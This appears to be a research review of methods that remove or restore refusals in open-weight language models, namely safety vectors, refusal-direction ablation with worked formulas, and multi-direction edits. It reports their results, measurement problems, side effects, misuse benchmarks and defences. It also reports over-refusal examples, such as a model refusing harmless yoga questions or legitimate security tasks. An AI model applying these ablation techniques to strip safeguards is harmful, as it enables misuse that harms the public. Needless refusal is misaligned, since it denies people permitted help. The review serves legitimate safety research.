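The last row comes from the most recent of these tests. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models on harmless data, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused less than before. Training on code cut the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 78 to 14 percent but barely affected Qwen3. Adding a safety vector brought that Llama model back up to 68 percent. Methods that retrain the model reached 89 and 99 percent, but took hours instead of seconds. Fine-tuning had lowered the refusal rate of one Llama 3.1 model only from 80 to 78 percent, and adding the vector raised it to 97 percent.

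The medical model's results depended heavily on the strength of the vector. Adding a fifth of it raised refusals from 57.5 to 72 percent and left the exam score almost unchanged. A separate run at full strength broke the model, lowering refusals to 13.5 percent and the exam score to 20.7 percent, which is below guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found that Llama 2 kept its performance almost up to full strength, so a setting that works on one model can ruin another. RESTA did poorly on the medical model, recovering 2.5 points of refusals while lowering the exam score by four points.

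### Does the vector contain only safety?

Methods like Safe LoRA assume that safety has its own directions in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They extracted the main directions in which each aligned model's weights differ from its base model's, then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers.

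Keeping only the part of the maths update that lay along the alignment directions improved the model's maths more than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Doing the same with the harmful update made the model more harmful. Any change along the alignment directions seems to have a large effect. Projection also keeps the part of an update that lies along a direction regardless of its sign, so it can preserve a change that reverses safety training.

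Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on a mixture of data, one fifth of it harmful, and removed the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, and the model lost more of its maths ability. They found the same pattern in models fine-tuned for safety alone, which suggests that the helpfulness training mixed into ordinary chat models is not the only cause.

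*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It identifies individual weights that a model needs to produce harmful answers, and finds that the weights for different kinds of harm overlap heavily with one another but little with those for answering trivia questions. Both results can be true, because one concerns the broad directions in which training moves a model and the other concerns particular weights. Ma and colleagues, whose filter separated uncensored from harmless task vectors almost perfectly, also compared each model with a close uncensored copy of itself. The smaller the difference between two models, the more likely it is to consist mostly of changes related to safety.

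### Does subtraction work as well as addition?

Several of these studies measured the removal of safety training without describing it that way. Subtracting the whole safety vector from the model it came from gives exactly the weights of the unaligned counterpart, so the counterpart's scores are also the scores for complete subtraction. Hsu and colleagues report such scores for models fine-tuned only on harmful examples. Removal was nearly complete on both models, as the share of harmful requests they did not refuse rose from 3 to 96 percent on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 7 to 95 percent on Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation from 1 to 10, Llama 2 fell from 6.3 to 4.5, while Llama 3 rose from 5.2 to 5.9.

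The effect of subtracting a vector also depends on which counterpart model was used to make it. Adding half a chat vector is the same as adding all of it and then subtracting half, so the half-strength experiment by Huang and colleagues also tests partial removal. On Chinese-LLaMA, unsafe replies about insults rose from 2.5 percent at full strength to 47.5 percent at half, and GPT-4's grade for general answers fell from 7.1 to 4.6. Subtracting the difference between a chat model and its base removes much of the chat ability along with the safety. A safety vector made from an uncensored version of the model should be more selective. Adding an uncensored vector is the same as subtracting a safety vector, so Ma and colleagues in effect subtracted part of one whenever they merged an uncensored task vector into a model.

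Adding safety back seems to work less completely than removing it. In every row of the table that gives a starting figure, the repaired model let through 1.6 to 6 times as many harmful requests as the original. But the comparison favours subtraction, because subtracting the full vector produces a model that someone has already trained, while a repair adds the vector to a model that has since learned something else, a combination nobody has trained. A fair test would subtract a safety vector from models fine-tuned for other purposes and measure both their refusals and the skills they kept. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that the same weight arithmetic could be used to degrade safety on purpose, but they tested it only as a repair.

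Making a vector that removes safety training is also easier than making one that restores it. *LSSF* points out that undoing safety training takes only a little fine-tuning on toxic data, while instilling it is much harder. Repairs depend on the original developer having done the safety training.

### The same operations in both directions

Making and applying a safety vector takes as many operations as averaging two models, whether γ is positive or negative. If no unaligned counterpart exists, someone has to make one by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 250,000 tokens, a generous allowance for 100 examples, this takes about 10^17 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude below the one-third mark. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this kind of fine-tuning to make a vector that restores safety.

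*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes reversing refusal ablation by writing the original model's refusal direction back into the weights of a fine-tuned model that has lost it.

A compute threshold low enough to catch someone who subtracts a safety vector would also catch a company repairing its medical chatbot. Telling the two apart requires testing the model's behaviour or comparing its weights with a reference. The licence for *SafeTune* instead restricts use by purpose. It allows free use for research, education and auditing, and prohibits uses that degrade the safety behaviour of deployed models.

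## What is the refusal direction?

The refusal direction is a difference between activations inside a single model. Finding it doesn't require a second model, as making a safety vector does, because a safety vector is a difference between two models' weights. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by comparing how chat models process harmful and harmless requests, and showed that the models' refusals depend on it. People who remove refusals rely on this finding. It also suggests that during safety training, models learn to refuse very different requests largely through one internal signal.

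### A difference between two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream just before the model began its answer. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (average harmful activation) − (average harmless activation)

Averaging cancels much of what varies from one request to the next, such as wording, and leaves what consistently separates the two sets. Dividing d by its length gives a vector r of length 1 that points the same way. Each layer yields a candidate direction. The researchers kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible.

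For an activation x, the two interventions are

removal: x′ = x − r(r·x)

addition: x′ = x + d

The dot product r·x multiplies the matching entries of r and x and adds up the results. It measures how far x extends along r, and the removal formula subtracts that much of r from x.

Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers instead of several thousand, and the average activation is (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r is (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average, r·x is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and removal gives

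(4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12).

For the harmless average, r·x is 1.4, and removal gives

(1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12).

The two averages land on the same point, so later layers receive the same values from this place in the model for an average harmful request as for an average harmless one. Addition instead moves the harmless average from (1, 1) to (4, 5), where the harmful average was.

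Activations for individual requests vary around these averages, and removing the component along r leaves any differences between them that are perpendicular to r. Removal also changes the harmless activations, which lose a component of 1.4 in this example, so ordinary answers can change too.

### Editing the weights or editing the activations

Someone can apply the removal formula while the model runs, after every step that adds to the residual stream. Or they can change the weights once, so that no layer writes along r in the first place. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the stream, the edit is

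W′ = W − r(rᵀW),

which subtracts from each column of W the part that lies along r.

A matrix W with columns (2, 1) and (0, 5) turns the input (1, 1) into the sum of its columns, (2, 6). Removing r = (0.6, 0.8) from that output while the model runs gives (2, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). Removing r from the matrix instead gives W′, with columns (0.8, −0.6) and (−2.4, 1.8), which also add up to (−1.6, 1.2). The two methods give the same output for any input h, because W′h = Wh − r(r·Wh).

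The same reasoning extends to the whole model. Write P(x) for x − r(r·x). Projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each part and adding them up, and projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once. In the model with the run-time edit, the stream x that enters a layer has already lost its component along r. When the layer adds its output a, projecting again changes only the new part:

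P(x + a) = x + P(a).

The model with edited weights writes P(a) directly. Both models start from the same projected embedding, the vector that represents each token before the first layer. Their residual streams therefore match after the first layer and, by the same reasoning, after every later layer, so the two models produce the same output.

The proof that editing the weights is equivalent to removing the direction at run time assumes that the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream, and that nothing rescales a layer's output before it reaches the stream. Some architectures do rescale it, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) notes that part of the removed direction then gets back into the stream. When both conditions hold, a model with edited files gives the same answers as a model with its original files and a few added lines of code at run time, but a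 rule about modified weights would cover only the edited files.

### Results on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had trained their models with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between answers, and others had used ordinary fine-tuning. The main test used 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. One score was based on stock refusal phrases, and the other on a classifier's judgement of whether the answer was unsafe.

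The unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. For example, Llama 3 8B declined to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to drugs, but wrote it after the direction was removed. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results show that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

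A second test measured how often the edited models complied with 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. The three Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 percent, compared with 7 to 10 percent before the edit. Llama 2 complied with 23 percent in its 7-billion-parameter version and 4 percent in its 70-billion one. But these tests included each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text, and Llama 2's contains explicit safety guidelines. Without system prompts, the two Llama models complied with 80 and 63 percent, while the Qwen rates barely changed. Much of the refusal that remained in Llama 2 after the edit therefore depended on text that anyone running the model can leave out. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the prompt explains the whole difference, and suggest that the two families may respond differently to system-level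 instructions.

The weight edit caused little loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest model of each family answered correctly before and after the edit.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
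| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. The benchmark includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models learn to refuse. Arditi and colleagues consider all their measures of general quality flawed in some way, but the scores overall rule out a large loss of ability.

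These results imply that safety training left the models' knowledge of harmful subjects in place and added a control over whether they use it. The same pattern appeared under both kinds of training, so it is probably not specific to one developer's method. The pattern is compatible with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that no distinct set of directions in the weights carries safety alone, because many weights can contribute to one signal in the activations.

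Attacks that don't change the weights can also act on the refusal direction. Some nonsensical-looking strings make a model comply when a user adds them to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues studied one such string on the smallest Qwen model. When they added it to harmful requests, the activations lay about as far along the refusal direction as those for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length had little effect. The attention heads that normally write most to the refusal direction attended less to the request and more to the added string. This is one string on one model, but it shows that the direction also matters when the weights are unchanged.

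### Recognising harm and refusing

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect when someone intervenes on it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. If it did, removing it would leave a model unable to recognise harmful requests.

Later work mostly suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a second direction for harmfulness. Adding it leads models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) finds that the angle between the two directions varies from layer to layer, and reports the same structure in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions diverge most in the late layers. The paper hypothesizes that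 some attacks work by suppressing the refusal signal, whether or not the harm signal remains.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measures a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, so they are nearly perpendicular. It also finds that refusal tracked harm in two of the four models tested and moral content more broadly in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. The evidence that the harm direction has a causal effect is weaker. Adding it reversed a third of the judgements made by one Qwen model, but a similar result on Llama 3.1 8B disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a proper control.

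On this account, a model represents which requests are harmful, and safety training connects part of that representation to refusal. Refusal ablation removes the connection, so the edited model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

Safety training may mostly strengthen a refusal signal that the model had already picked up in pre-training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Connor Kissane and others, who found that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions carry over between a chat model and its base.

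### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for other directions that stop refusals when removed, cause more refusals the more strongly they are added, and leave harmless answers unchanged.

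They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Given perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, the cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …

in which no λ is negative. With two vectors, this is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. As the cones gained dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones.

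The directions in a cone could still all act through a single mechanism. Removing a vector v does not change how far an activation extends along a perpendicular vector r, but later layers compute new values from the altered activation, and these can affect r. Wollschläger and colleagues confirmed that two perpendicular refusal directions influenced each other in this way. They then searched for directions that did not influence each other at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together steadily raised the success rate, and removing four matched or beat removing the average-difference direction. Removing several average-difference directions from different layers brought no such gain.

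This is good evidence that refusal in that model relies on more than one mechanism. It is weaker evidence of how many, because each further direction was less effective than the last and the search trained every direction toward the same target answers.

Averaging the activations of harmful requests hides how they are spread out. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) treat these activations as a cloud with several dense regions and derive a direction from each region. These directions overlap strongly. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that seven ordinary chat models complied with.

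| Model | Unmodified | One direction (average difference) | One direction (found by gradient search) | Two to seven directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 15% | 32% | 88% |
| Qwen 7B | 43% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 46% | 75% | 46% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% | 88% | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18% | 78% | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 39% | 92% | 96% |

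Removing several directions worked best on every model, but the comparison favours that method. Piras and colleagues ran up to 512 trials to find the best combination and reported the best of six versions, while the average-difference method had no comparable search. On Gemma 2, a better single direction did nearly as well as several, so the low score for one direction there came mostly from a poor estimate. The strongest evidence for several directions comes from the two Llama models, where the gap was more than 50 points whichever single direction was used. But those tests included the default system prompt, which made a large difference for Llama 2 in the earlier study. Piras and colleagues also could not reproduce the 23 percent that Arditi and colleagues had measured for Llama 2 7B.

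A model may decline a request because it is dangerous or too vague to answer, or because the user asks about a body the model does not have. Joad and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 such categories in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

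Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The models refused more harmful requests and, correspondingly, more harmless ones. The style of refusal differed, with some directions leading to replies about illegality and others to replies about not being human. However, at the strengths covered by the paper's full results, the models refused nearly everything. Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless requests whichever direction was added, so any difference between directions would be hard to see. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at weaker strengths, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

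Removal gave a less uniform result. In a pooled test, removing a direction computed from a single category eliminated fewer than a fifth of the refusals in 26 of 33 cases. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 70 to 87 percent. Because the mixed direction is still a single direction, this result supports a shared core, and it suggests that a narrow sample of refusals gives a poor estimate of it. Joad and colleagues found the same structure when they broke the activations down into simpler features: many kinds of refusal share a small set, and a long tail is specific to a style or subject. They also report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where removing it eliminated only 2 to 14 percent of refusals.

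Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, take a position between the two sides. They studied how fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to resist attacks shifted its activations. One dominant direction governed refusal. Several smaller perpendicular directions represented features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and they strengthened or weakened the dominant one. This would help explain why presenting a harmful request as fiction can work as an attack.

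Much of the disagreement arises because how a model represents refusal is a separate question from what it takes to remove it. Young points out that a representation with many dimensions does not prove that removing refusal requires removing many directions. The evidence that the representation is complex is strong, since four groups found this using different methods. The evidence that removal needs several directions is mixed and depends on the model, and Young's tests on newer releases found no uniform trend. The mixed direction of Joad and colleagues worked, which is evidence against fully separate mechanisms for each kind of harm. But Wollschläger and colleagues got better results by combining independent directions, which they should not have if refusal were a single switch. Safety training seems to produce one shared decision to refuse, with some backup and a good deal of variation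 in how the model expresses it.

### The comparison matters too

An average-difference direction also depends on which harmless requests researchers use for comparison. If the harmful requests concern hacking and the harmless ones concern cooking, the difference mixes refusal with subject matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) deals with this by pairing each refused prompt with a minimally edited version on the same topic that the model should answer. With these pairs, the researchers could separate refusals for safety from refusals for lack of knowledge.

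However, a cleaner comparison may not give a direction that works. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried topic-matched and unmatched comparisons on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that refused all ten test requests. Directions from the unmatched comparison could eliminate all ten refusals, while those from the matched comparison eliminated at most one.

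Petrov attributes this to matching, which cancels so much of the difference that the remaining vector is too short to have an effect. This is doubtful because the removal formula uses a vector of length 1, so differences of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) give the same r and therefore the same edit. A small difference could still be harder to measure accurately, which could make its direction wrong. The experiment used only ten requests and one small model with an unusual architecture.

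Even so, it shows how a failed attempt to remove refusals can mislead. Someone who had tested Petrov's model only with the matched comparison would have concluded that its refusals were robust, even though using different harmless prompts removed all of them. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say their way of extracting the direction is probably not the best one.

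## What changes in practice when refusals are removed?

An edited model that no longer refuses a request may still answer it badly, and even a good answer may contain only information that a search engine would find. A lower refusal rate therefore does not show that the model has kept its abilities or become more useful to someone who wants to do harm, and each of these has to be tested separately.

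### Do newer models resist the edit?

The developer of one removal method reported in 2026 that older models lose their refusals easily, but that removing a refusal direction often fails on the latest ones. Young tested this claim on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. Some of the tested methods removed one or more refusal directions. The developer's own method instead adjusts individual weight matrices until their outputs for harmful requests resemble their outputs for harmless ones.

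All the methods had the same search budget and the same limit on how much they could change the model's predictions on harmless requests. Young gave every edited model 972 harmful requests that the search had not used, and a classifier model, WildGuard, classified each reply as a refusal or not. The table shows the percentage of requests refused by the older and the newer release.

| Model pair | Unmodified | After removing refusal directions (average of methods) | After adjusting matrices without a direction |
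|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 31.3 → 42.1 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 61.4 → 66.1 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 21.5 → 58.3 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 14.5 → 13.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 24.8 → 42.1 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

Refusals were harder to remove from some newer releases but not from others. After direction-based removal, the newer release kept between 1 point less refusal than the older one (Mistral) and 37 points more (OLMo). With the other method, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more.

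Part of the increase existed before any edit, since the newer Mistral and Qwen models had refusal rates 13 to 18 points higher than their predecessors. Allowing for this, direction-based removal worked about as well on the newer Qwen models as on the older ones, and better on the newer Mistral. OLMo is the clearest case of real resistance to removal, because its two releases refused about equally often before editing. Even so, the newer OLMo refused only 11 percent of requests after it was edited with the method that does not use a direction.

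The other differences are less certain. When Young repeated the searches on the smallest pair with a different random seed, all ten results changed, by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. The larger models had only one run each. The increase for Gemma came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer Gemma refused slightly less than the older one. One direction-based method failed on Gemma 4, which still refused 90 percent of requests, while the method that uses no direction cut its refusals to less than 1 percent. A developer who tried only the failed method could have concluded that Gemma 4 was robust.

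A determined person can also achieve lower refusal rates than those in Young's study. A publicly available edited version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4 percent of the requests, compared with 14 percent for the best version in the study. For Olmo 3.1, the figures were 0.7 and 10.8 percent.

Searching for a good edit takes more compute than making a single edit, but still very little. On one Nvidia H200, the median search took 18 minutes for the direction-based methods and 81 minutes for the other method. If the H200 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, the Commission's formula gives roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP for the shorter search and 2 × 10^18 FLOP for the longer one. Even the longer search takes less compute than fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens.

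### Why refusal counts disagree

Removal tools usually count refusals by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "illegal". This method can count a full answer as a refusal because it includes a warning that the activity is illegal, and it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases.

Young measured how often 42 edited models refused, both by searching their answers for 33 phrases and by having WildGuard judge the same answers. When the search covered only the first 100 tokens of each answer, the two average refusal rates were within a percentage point of each other, but the rates for individual models differed by 7 points on average, in either direction. Searching the full answers gave an average refusal rate 8 points higher than WildGuard's, because warnings tend to come late in long answers and can contain the listed phrases.

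*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), an earlier study, found a larger gap. Of 900 answers from edited models, the phrase count classed 72 percent as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 96 percent that way. Most disagreements were over answers with disclaimers. In an unreviewed report, one user of a removal tool found the opposite. The phrase count found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33.

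Automatic judges make mistakes too. Young cites a benchmark that measured agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phrase counting scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and specially trained judges about 0.81. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models, and editing seems to make judging harder. On the same scale, phrase counting and WildGuard agreed with each other at 0.73 on the unmodified models and 0.40 on the larger edited ones. WildGuard's developer also makes the OLMo models and used some of the same data to train both. This could bias WildGuard's results for OLMo, but a second judge found nearly the same increase, 32 points to WildGuard's 37.

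The tools use a count of refusal phrases to choose among possible edits, so the choice of measure affects the models as well as the statistics about them. A search that minimises this count may favour an edit that changes a model's wording more than its willingness to comply.

An answer that is not a refusal may still be harmless. Another classifier judged 75 percent of the non-refusals from the larger edited models to be harmful.

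### Does the model keep its abilities?

In a 2025 study, Young ran four removal tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Young could compare test scores before and after the edit for three of the models and three of the tools. The table gives the unmodified score and the range across the tools, in percent.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Common sense (HellaSwag) |
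|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.4 → 49.0–49.4 | 44.6 → 40.1–44.4 | 77.8 → 77.6–78.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 → 59.0–59.5 | 48.5 → 47.6–48.4 | 83.3 → 83.1–83.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 68.0 → 66.5–68.0 | 70.9 → 52.1–72.4 | 78.6 → 77.1–78.5 |

Scores for knowledge and common sense hardly changed. Maths scores were more sensitive, and the largest loss was nearly 19 points, on the Yi model. Young suggests that the parts of the network used for maths may overlap with those used for refusal. But the other two tools left the same model's maths score almost unchanged or slightly better, so the loss probably came from how one tool made its edit. The comparison is not quite fair, because Young did not adjust the tools to remove the same share of refusals, and a gentler edit may also have removed fewer refusals.

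Young's 2026 study added tests of coding and of following precise instructions. The 42 edited models' average scores over five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Some losses on single tests were larger. For example, one edited OLMo 2 lost 13 points on a coding test.

Removing refusals more thoroughly can lower a model's test scores. In some models, including Gemma 4, rescaling lets part of the removed direction back into the residual stream. When Young corrected one method for this, the refusal rate fell from 40 to about 20 percent, but the average test score dropped by 21 points. Instruction following fell by 10 points and one coding test by 53.

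The limit on changes to the model's predictions did not prevent these losses in ability. It applied only to the first token of an answer, and the size of the change there was almost unrelated to how much ability the model lost. The change over whole answers was more closely related to the loss.

An informal test compared the original Qwen3.5 27B with a version edited to remove refusals, which has about 216,000 downloads. The edited model scored 83.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 84.4 percent for the original. On TruthfulQA it scored about 6 or 7 points lower, depending on the scoring method, in line with the drops that Arditi and colleagues found on older models. One possible reason is that TruthfulQA covers subjects close to those that models refuse. Another is that the edit makes a model more inclined to agree with popular beliefs.

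Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, can do more damage to its answers. Young cites work by Kristina Nikolić and colleagues on models trained to refuse harmless subjects. Jailbreaking these models cut the accuracy of their answers by up to 92 percent.

### Side effects on judgement

Standard benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, so they can miss a change in how a model makes decisions when there is no correct answer. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested for such changes with a task unrelated to refusal. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of briefs about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, and decided whether to bet on the share price rising or falling. The test covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision. Fafuła ran it on a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3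 model and an edited version of each, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The unmodified models never refused, so any difference was a side effect.

Given the same evidence, the edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both edited models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when required to criticise their own decision. The edit slightly lowered Gemma's stated confidence and clearly raised Qwen's. Neither the original nor the edited models could predict the market.

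The optimism result is the most reliable of these because Fafuła registered that prediction in advance. A second registered prediction, about low confidence, failed. The analysis of uncertainty words was exploratory. Both edited models came from the same uploader, so the experiment cannot show whether other people's edits have the same effect.

Downloaded models can also differ from their originals in ways unrelated to the edit. The edited Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared models quantized in different ways, and the clean experiment overturned its main result.

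### Compliance is not competence

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, tested whether removing refusals makes a model better at legitimate security work. They used three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and 60 prompts, of which 30 were defensive tasks such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 tested general ability, and 10 were requests for misuse that the models ought to refuse. The table shows average results on a scale from 0 to 1.

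| Condition | Security score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Adapter trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction made the models much more willing to help with misuse but hardly any better at security. Across three models and 10 misuse prompts, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.10 to 0.47, or from 3 to about 14 out of 30. The sample is small, but removing a random direction did not increase unsafe answers.

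The gain in security was small because the unmodified models refused only 17 percent of the defensive tasks, so refusal caused few of their failures. In a smaller pilot, the same edit lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models, which suggests that the gain of 0.04 may be noise.

The adapter improved the security score far more. David and Gervais trained it on 240 examples, which took at most about 10^16 FLOP for the largest of the three models. The figure of 0.87 may overstate its ability, because the training examples were synthetic and the scoring checked answers against set rules. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, the model with the adapter solved two and the unmodified model solved one. Still, the comparison shows that teaching a small model a narrow skill can also take very little compute.

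In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) studied a task on which refusal was a real obstacle. They wanted examples of insecure code to train vulnerability detectors, so they gave safe Python code to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and asked for versions with a common database flaw. The 14-billion-parameter model refused every time, while the 3-billion one almost never refused. The 7-billion model refused 73 percent of prompts from one collection and 5 percent from another.

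Refusal ablation cut refusals to zero or nearly zero at every model size, and more than 93 percent of the resulting code was still valid Python. But the edited 3-billion-parameter model introduced the flaw in only 25 to 48 percent of cases, compared with 89 to 90 percent for the 7-billion model and 88 to 97 percent for the 14-billion model. Carleo and colleagues conclude that ablation unlocks abilities a model already has but does not create missing ones.

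Removing refusals raised the largest model's success rate from zero to around 90 percent, because refusal was the only obstacle. It barely helped the small model, which refusals had not been holding back. The 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models did about equally well, probably because the task was too easy to show a difference. The edited models ran on an ordinary laptop without a dedicated graphics card. The experiment covers one programming language, one type of flaw and one model family.

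### Help for terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test, a pilot benchmark that its director, Adam Hadley, described in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the models were publicly available versions whose makers had removed the safety training. Each prompt asked for help with terrorist activity and stated a harmful, neutral or research purpose.

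The two models with refusals removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Hadley does not give the rates for their unmodified counterparts, but across all models, about a third of answers gave what the graders considered real assistance beyond an ordinary search. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the stated purpose was research instead of causing harm. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. In 15 percent of answers, the model gave a warning and then the content, which a count of refusal phrases would record as a refusal.

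To measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives, the organisation ran web searches equivalent to each prompt and compared the results with the model's answer. This is a better test than counting refusals. Of the 27 models, 15 produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. But the test measures the text of an answer, not what a person could do with it. The article also reports only compliance for the two models whose refusals had been removed, so it does not show how much more useful they were than ordinary models.

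Hadley considers all the figures lower bounds, because each prompt allowed one attempt with no follow-up questions. The benchmark is his own organisation's project, and he uses it to argue for more such testing. His incident tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 different tools. It therefore also matters what models do with their safety training intact.

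### Defences before release

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so any protection against refusal ablation has to be in the weights before release. Young reviews several attempts to build in such protection.

One defense repeatedly removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Lei Yu and colleagues used it to cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B from 53 to 10 percent. Yuanbo Xie and colleagues removed the direction at random moments in training and reported that attack success rates fell by about 95 percent.

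Another way to make a model resist ablation is to train it to give longer refusals, which spreads the refusal signal over many tokens instead of concentrating it at the start of the answer. In tests by Harethah Abu Shairah and colleagues, ablation reduced the refusal rates of models trained this way by at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent for ordinary models.

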